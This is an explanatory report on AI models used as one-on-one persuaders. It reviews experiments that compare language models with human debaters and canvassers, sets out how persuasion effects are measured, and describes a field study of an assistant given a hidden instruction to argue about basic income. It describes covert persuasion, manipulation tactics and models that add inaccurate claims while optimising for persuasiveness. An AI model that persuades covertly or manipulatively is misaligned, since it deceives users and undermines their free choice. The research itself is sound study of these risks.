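# AI agents as one-on-one persuaders at global scale: feasibility, effectiveness and ethics

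## What one-on-one persuasion by AI is and how its effect is measured

In one-on-one persuasion by AI, a large language model (an AI system that is trained on text and replies in ordinary language) holds a separate conversation with each of many people to change what they believe, want or do. Campaigns and charities have long used human canvassers to do this at the door or by phone. An AI agent (a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps) can do it with thousands of people at once.

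In an early case from December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania Democrat running for the US House of Representatives, began using an AI phone agent named Ashley to call likely voters in her party's primary. Its calls opened with "Hello. My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer", according to PoliticsPA's *PA-10*. The start-up Civox built the agent with a second company, Conversation Labs, and gave it a slightly metallic voice to remind people that they were talking to an AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023), Ashley also told people that it was recording the call, answered questions about Daniels's platform, and offered contact with a real person when it had no answer. Civox would not disclose its exact price but said it was between that of a prerecorded call and that of a paid human caller.

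Voters' reactions varied. *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (Tong and Coster, 2023) quotes one voter, David Fish, who liked that the caller "didn't try to fool me". Daniels's spokesperson said in an Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews that some people talked at length, while many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated line. In a demonstration for the same report, Ashley handled health care and election integrity well but then described Cheetos as "health-conscious".

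Daniels finished third in the April 2024 primary with 14.4 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania's 10th Congressional District election, 2024 (April 23 Democratic primary)*. This result doesn't show whether the calls worked, because nobody knows how the same voters would have voted without them.

### How a persuasive agent works

Civox said only that Ashley combined more than 20 AI models, some open-source and some proprietary. Academics publish more detail. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for a chatbot that argued by text for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges.

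The instructions (the "prompt") begin with the goal. They then list rules of conduct in order of priority: write at an eighth-grade reading level, keep each reply to 60 words, ask what the other person thinks, name their emotions, and try facts if a story does not work. Prepared material comes next, in this case rebuttals to three objections that the researchers expected. For instance, if a participant thinks the students should first become legal residents, the chatbot can reply that this requires an employer looking for specialized skills, which someone who has not yet been to college does not have.

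Each time the participant sent a message, the model received these instructions and the conversation so far. It drafted reasoning that the participant never saw, then wrote its reply. In the median conversation, the participant took four turns and typed 98.5 words, and the model took five turns and wrote 258 words.

A campaign also needs a list of people to contact, a channel and a record of the conversations. The channel can be a chat window, text messages (which US campaigns were also using in 2026) or a phone line. A phone line requires software to turn speech into text and back. Ashley used voters' profiles to choose what to talk about, as Tong and Coster reported, and Daniels's staff could read the transcripts afterwards, look for common themes and contact voters themselves. The record makes it possible to catch mistakes, but it also contains what named people said about politics. Mike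 Nellis, who runs a Democratic digital agency, told the Associated Press that he did not know how secure such data would be.

A broadcast advertisement delivers one message to everybody and cannot answer questions. A prerecorded call reaches people individually, but the recording is the same whatever they say. A human canvasser can listen and answer, but only to one person at a time. An AI agent can also hold a conversation, with far less of a limit on how many people it can talk to at once. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) illustrates the difference with celebrity endorsements: a company cannot film a separate advertisement for each customer, but a chatbot can tailor its pitch to each one.

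*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) points out that a system that adapts to each reply can also adapt its manipulation, that a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice, and that humans review hardly any of the vast number of conversations.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used working definition by O'Keefe, under which persuasion must be intentional, must succeed, and must leave the other person free to choose. Burtell and Woodside don't require intent, because a chatbot can alter beliefs without anyone having planned it. This difference matters little for an agent like Ashley, since the campaign intends to persuade. The requirement of free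 choice matters more, because it excludes threats.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. Deception is causing someone to believe something false, which can be about the subject, the speaker or the speaker's purpose.

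Suppose a health service sets up an agent to persuade a widower to get a flu vaccination. If the agent tells him how well the vaccine works and what side effects to expect, that is rational persuasion. If it detects that he is grieving and exploits his fear of dying alone, that is manipulation, even if every sentence is true. If it poses as a nurse, that is deception, even if the medical facts are right. Disclosure means telling him that he is talking to an AI and, where relevant, who runs it and what it is for. Consent is his free and informed agreement to the conversation. A call can have disclosure without consent. Ashley identified itself and its candidate in its first sentence, but the people it called had not agreed to the conversation beforehand.

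Chen and colleagues used a persona similar to the nurse in a real experiment. Some participants talked with a chatbot that introduced itself as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas, and argued for the same tuition policy. The chatbot's identity was invented, but its aim was plain. In covert persuasion the aim is hidden, though the agent may say nothing false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test condition, in which a model had a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Hiding a purpose becomes deception once the person comes away with a false idea of it, for example that the agent was a neutral source of information.

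These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

The result of persuasion also doesn't show what method was used. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm by subverting someone's reasoning, whether or not it works, while outcome harm occurs only if the person changes in a way that hurts them. In their experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it swayed people. Honest argument can also lead to harm. For example,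 good evidence might persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child whose allergy they don't know about.

### Exposure and acceptance

A message has to reach people before it can move them. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps: a person first receives a message, then accepts it or does not. Chen and colleagues argue that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because the researchers arrange the exposure themselves. Separating the two steps, and allowing for effects that fade, gives a simple formula:

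**people changed = people approached × share who engage × effect among those who engage × share of the effect that lasts**

Figures from Chen and colleagues show how it behaves. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with their chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9 percent. In a separate experiment with paid participants, the researchers put the effect of the tuition conversation at roughly 13 percentage points straight afterwards and 5 points five weeks later, so about 38 percent of it lasted. Now imagine showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults:

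130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 people

The inputs are rough. The paper's appendix lists effects of 15.5 and 6.9 points for the tuition question alone, which would raise the total to about 79,000. In both cases, the second factor excludes nearly everyone. Because the factors multiply, doubling the share who engage would raise the total as much as doubling the persuasive effect.

The factors also depend on each other. People who answer an advertisement differ from people who take paid surveys. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage. Multiplying one group's engagement by the other group's effect therefore probably overstates the chatbot's effect. The result is also a net figure, so people whom the conversation pushes the other way offset those it persuades.

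### How to read an effect

Researchers measure the effect of a conversation by randomly choosing who has it. If Daniels's campaign had simply found that voters who stayed on the line with Ashley liked Daniels more than voters who hung up, that would prove very little, because people who already like a candidate are more willing to listen. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to talk with a chatbot that identified itself as an AI, talk with "Nicole", watch a video of a human advocate, or watch a video on an unrelated topic. Without any treatment, randomly formed groups should give about the same answers on average, so a gap afterwards that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the treatment. Asking people how persuasive a message seems is no substitute, because their ratings rarely match its effect on opinions.

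The size of the gap depends on what the comparison group did. If that group watched an unrelated video, the gap measures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. If it chatted with the same model about a neutral subject, the gap excludes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards slanted toward one option, so their results measure only the model's effect beyond that of one-sided reading. A five-point gap is therefore a stronger result in their study than in one that used an unrelated video.

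The same persuasion effect can look larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised the share of people supporting in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points. The average answer to the same question rose by 0.476 on a five-point agreement scale, or about 12 percent of the scale's range. The share in support changes only when somebody crosses into agreement, while the average also moves when a firm opponent becomes a mild one. Researchers report both kinds of result in percentage points, which makes them easy to confuse. A summary table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 12-point change in views on policy issues a few rows away from a 40-point rise in people's error rate in a sabotage experiment, but the two results measure different things and shouldn't be ranked against each other.

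Some researchers divide by the standard deviation instead, a measure of how widely answers vary:

effect in standard deviations = (treated average − control average) ÷ standard deviation

A 6-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if answers typically spread 30 points around the average, and 0.4 if they spread only 15. Measuring shifts this way makes different scales comparable, but it also makes the same shift look bigger on a question where people mostly agreed to begin with.

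All these numbers are averages with a margin of error. For the 20.3-point effect the margin runs from about 17 to 24.

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which recruited and usually paid participants pay attention to a message or conversation and then answer questions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of their human video's effect would remain a day after viewing if it ran as a real YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14 percent, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent. They did not ask about the chatbot. The estimate of 57,000 above is based on the assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the experiment. If it kept only 14 percent, the total would be about 8,000.

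A field experiment tests this directly, in people's ordinary lives. A campaign could take a list of voters, have the agent call a random half, and later survey both groups. The fair comparison includes everyone on the list, even those who never picked up. Suppose support is half a percentage point higher in the group the agent called, and one in ten people in that group talked to it. If a missed call has no effect, the effect among those who talked is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 points. The half-point difference is the product of the formula's second and third factors, measured among the voters the campaign is targeting. Few such studies exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, but limited evidence from real-world settings.

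### The four views

Some people think AI already persuades better than skilled humans do. Others reply that this hardly matters because most people will never have a conversation in which an AI tries to persuade them. Some, including Daniels, think persuasion by an AI that identifies itself can do good. She argued that it lets more people take part in politics and helps candidates without large donors. Others oppose all mass use because they think it wrongs the people it targets and endangers public life. Burtell and Woodside worried early on that persuading millions of people at once could shift mass opinion faster than political institutions can cope with.

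The factual disputes are over how many people an agent could reach, what that would cost, and whether people who change their minds keep their new views after hearing the other side. People also disagree over whether an agent must always say that it is an AI, and over how much laws, AI companies and messaging services should permit. On February 8, 2024, before Daniels's primary, the US federal communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the existing limits on robocalls, according to Elias Law Group.

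## The view that AI already persuades better than skilled people

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. Early experiments gave this forecast little support. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, found in a search up to May 2025, that compared language models directly with human communicators. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 separate comparisons. On average, the models and the people differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

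That average combines very different tests. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which came before GPT-4. People who think AI now outperforms skilled persuaders point to larger experiments in which newer models hold a conversation. They believe that once someone is chatting with a well-instructed model, it will persuade them more than a trained human would.

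### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, then rated it again. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across setups, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

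Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. Talking with GPT-4o shifted their views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 10.5 and 6.9.

Larger models tended to be more persuasive, and training with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. The leading commercial models did not reliably follow this pattern. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be considerably larger. It also beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add less, about 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

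The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round made no clear difference, but adding a second model, a reward model, helped. It learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely downloadable Llama models achieved without it.

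This method made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that people can tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as massive proprietary ones. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive agent without accepting an AI company's restrictions. But that version of GPT-4o was about 3 points less persuasive than the best model in the study, and the method added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models.

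The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. Each model received one of eight prompts. The most successful, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than that basic prompt, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judgment and exchanges personal stories.

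Personalization has added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments, although many people had expected it to be AI's main advantage, especially after the controversy over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to have targeted voters by personality in 2016. In the *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. An earlier study, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found that GPT-4 messages written for a particular reader were no more persuasive, overall, than untargeted ones. Another earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear gain from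 customizing messages or from making them interactive. The *Science* experiment, which was much larger, did find a clear benefit from conversation.

These results measure the value of having a file on someone. Even a model with no file reads and answers what the participant types, so the results don't show that responding to the person is useless. A campaign could therefore get most of the effect without buying personal data.

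The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training, prompt and personalization would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. This combination also produced more inaccurate claims.

### Voters choosing between candidates

People rarely think about many of the 707 issues. Their opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this during national elections in the US, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

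In the US experiment, more than 2,000 participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. These shifts are small, but roughly four times as large as those measured for traditional advertisements in 2016 and 2020. In Canada, where more than 1,500 people took part in the week before the April 2025 election, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the US.

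Such a shift doesn't necessarily change anyone's vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump model. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps in Canada were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

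Each gap compares conversations supporting opposing candidates, so it combines the shift toward one with the shift toward the other. Compared with their own answers beforehand, American participants moved 2.1 points toward Harris or 1.4 toward Trump, depending on which candidate the conversation supported.

In Canada, instructing models to avoid facts and evidence cut the gain in votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. The researchers found no such difference in vote choice for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Facts therefore seem to help a model win votes in some contests, but the evidence is less consistent than in the *Science* experiment. In Poland, removing personalization did not detectably change vote choice, but it weakened the effect on how likely Trzaskowski's supporters said they were to vote.

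### Against debaters and canvassers

Unlike these two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had people compete against the AI, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, a website randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a typed conversation about one of ten British policy proposals. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

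The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. The best performers in each of these groups won up to £1,000.

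| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people, chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Averages could hide a few highly persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best persuader moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

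This is the strongest evidence for the view that AI already persuades better than skilled people. The researchers argue that organizations could use such systems to replace, not just assist, the people who persuade for them by text. In their view, the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability.

The comparison favors the AI in some ways. Canvassers typing to a stranger can't use their voice or physical presence. The website also blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, whereas a real text canvasser can paste in prepared answers. Persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better, as might a friend or doctor the listener already trusts.

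### Why the AI was ahead

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the result, the researchers tried both improving the debaters' performance and slowing the AI.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, in an analysis that compared each group with the AI from the same experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pooled the experiments.)

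The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin from −1.7 to +1.6). The restricted AI's conversations had about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so the number of turns doesn't explain the loss of its lead.

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, did fall, from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the slowed AI more human.

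Other evidence suggests that claims matter. Claim density explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. After controlling for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. In the earlier *Science* experiment, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference.

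In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI beat them by 6 points.

The throughput test shows that writing longer messages faster made the AI more persuasive. It doesn't prove that the additional claims caused the effect, because the researchers changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims separately. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or might simply make the case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments.

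Claim density also can't fully explain the results of the *Science* experiment. The reward model added 2.3 points to the Llama models' effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point. The system must have been picking replies that were better in some other way.

### How models differ

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people, on in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants and a $15 minimum wage. In the first experiment, talking with a model raised the share of people supporting the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. In the minimum wage conversations, the models argued against the increase and raised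 opposition by 13.6 points. Based on an earlier study, the researchers estimated that a human video would have raised it by 5.9 points.

All three researchers had worked on the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer result independently supports the claim that models have improved. It is weaker evidence that they persuade better than skilled people, because the video lasted at most a minute and could not answer questions, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in reply to what the participant said.

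The size of the effect varied by model. In the second experiment it was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap, but a Claude model also came first and Grok last in the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a Claude model the most persuasive in their experiments comparing AI with human experts at changing attitudes.

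The instruction to use facts and evidence, copied from the *Science* experiment, gave no overall advantage here. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The researchers also had an AI rate thousands of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Urging people to take a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, correlated most strongly with how far they moved, while citing sources and numbers did not correlate with it. This doesn't show that the urging persuaded them, since a model might make such suggestions mostly to people who already seem receptive.

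These findings are compatible with the throughput test, which compared the same kind of AI at two speeds. But they mean that a campaign could not assume that a model would become more persuasive when told to use more facts. It would have to test the particular model and prompt.

### From opinions to donations and signatures

Campaigns and charities usually want people to act. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

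Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors also gave about 13 pence more. Participants gave real money to a real charity, but they had just received that money and could give at most a pound. The researchers note that the results might differ for larger or recurring donations.

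For this experiment, the researchers replaced the prompt that had worked best on opinions with one telling the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. They did this because an earlier study had suggested that information about the issue itself was less effective at getting people to act.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, that used AI to try to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization. The models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so the persuasion was covert until the researchers explained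 it afterwards. Talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The setups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, an information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both kinds of prompt were about equally good at getting signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model choose among the strategies raised it most, by 23.7.

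The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing, but they could have missed a moderate one because the first experiment compared only 15 setups and the second only eight. The results for the information prompt are more informative because they show directly that a method can be better at changing minds but worse at getting people to act.

Part of the explanation is that opinions shifted mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who did. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the US election. The models mainly changed candidate preferences among the opposing candidate's supporters, but they made existing supporters of the candidate they argued for about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote.

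A campaign may therefore need one agent to win over opponents and another to get supporters to turn out, and it can't judge either agent by the other's results. A study that measures only opinions could miss much of what AI can do for a campaign with many sympathizers who have not yet acted.

### What is known about voice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed conversations, but an agent like Ashley, which called Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels's campaign, has to persuade by speaking.

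Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their own views instead. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model moved people about 1 point toward "not far enough" when told to maintain that position, and about 0.4 points toward "too far" when told to maintain the opposite. With no assigned position, it moved them about 0.4 points toward "not far enough". The researchers had not told the model to persuade anyone, so a campaign's agent might do better.

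*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also reports a clear effect from spoken conversations, but only 24 people took part in them, and they could read a transcript as they talked.

Spoken AI can therefore change opinions, but neither experiment compared it with a human caller, so neither shows that it would persuade better than one. The throughput test gives a reason to doubt that it would. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,760 words in a typical six-turn typed conversation, while the model and the participant in the feminism experiment together spoke about 1,310. A voice agent cannot deliver several paragraphs at once, so it would lose at least part of the advantage that put the AI ahead of the debaters. It is unclear whether human callers would also gain from tone of voice and rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only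 a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and none from adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations.

### Paid and willing participants

The main objection to all these experiments is that the participants had agreed to take part, usually for money. In the peer review file for the *Nature* election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee wrote that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters. The referee added that people in a real campaign would be distracted, cynical or reluctant. Participants in that study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

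Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would never opt in may respond differently. They reply that the AI's lead appeared in participants' first session, before they had practised the task, and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. They also argue that people who were just clicking through, or trying to please the researchers, would not still show an effect months later, as some participants did, though the effect was much smaller by then. In the *Science* experiment, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting.

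These replies are fairly convincing about the people who took part. The human persuaders also faced paid participants, so payment alone can't explain why the AI did better, though it could have helped the AI more. A participant paid £12 an hour has a reason to read a 294-word message, while a voter who receives it as a text might stop after the first line. The debaters' short messages might then lose less of their effect than the AI's long ones, but none of these experiments tested this.

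The replies also don't show that many people would start such a conversation without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from the petition experiments that the main obstacle to getting people to act may be reaching and engaging them, since every strategy worked once a conversation had started.

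## The view that people will not have the conversation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that models can change minds in experiments. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks it is harder to get someone's attention in the first place and then shift an opinion the person already has.

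In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that AIs can win a debate but can't make anyone listen. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen.

David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* experiment and the *Nature* election study, has the same doubt. He calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

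There is fairly wide agreement about what happens once a conversation starts, but not about how often people will start one. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot, fewer than one in 100 of the people who saw the advertisement chatted with it. But a company that runs a popular AI assistant doesn't have to advertise, because people already use the assistant, and the company could have it slip political arguments into conversations about other things.

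### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

The researchers built their own assistant, similar to ChatGPT, with web search, a voice mode and a phone version. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, it had no instructions about the policy they planned to test. Participants earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

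In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

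Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The hidden instruction was mild. It told the model to mention basic income in passing when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, the model was not to bring it up.

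The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects. It is also a policy an AI company might want to promote. Sam Altman, for instance, chairs a nonprofit that studies cash payments as a response to job losses from AI.

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
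|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point (margin −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (margin 17 to 25) |

The single conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect only just passed the researchers' test for statistical significance, and on the yes-or-no question it was indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during those weeks detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

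### Why the covert arguments did so little

The models could persuade people who talked to them. In a separate test with paid participants, a single conversation with DeepSeek about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, and one with Claude moved them by 0.82.

Much of the problem was that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. This raised the final share to 60 percent, but the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

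Arguing against basic income was also harder than arguing for it. The assistant raised the policy in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when in favor and 1.8 when opposed. Its arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging the supposed benefits.

Missed exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap, however. In some conversations the assistant mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard that side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was:

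0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Failing to reach people therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of what people did hear cut it by a further factor of five.

One likely reason is that the covert arguments were shorter. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Timing probably matters too, because people answered the questions immediately after the overt conversation but might have seen the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This estimate is less reliable because people's own behavior determined who was in that group.

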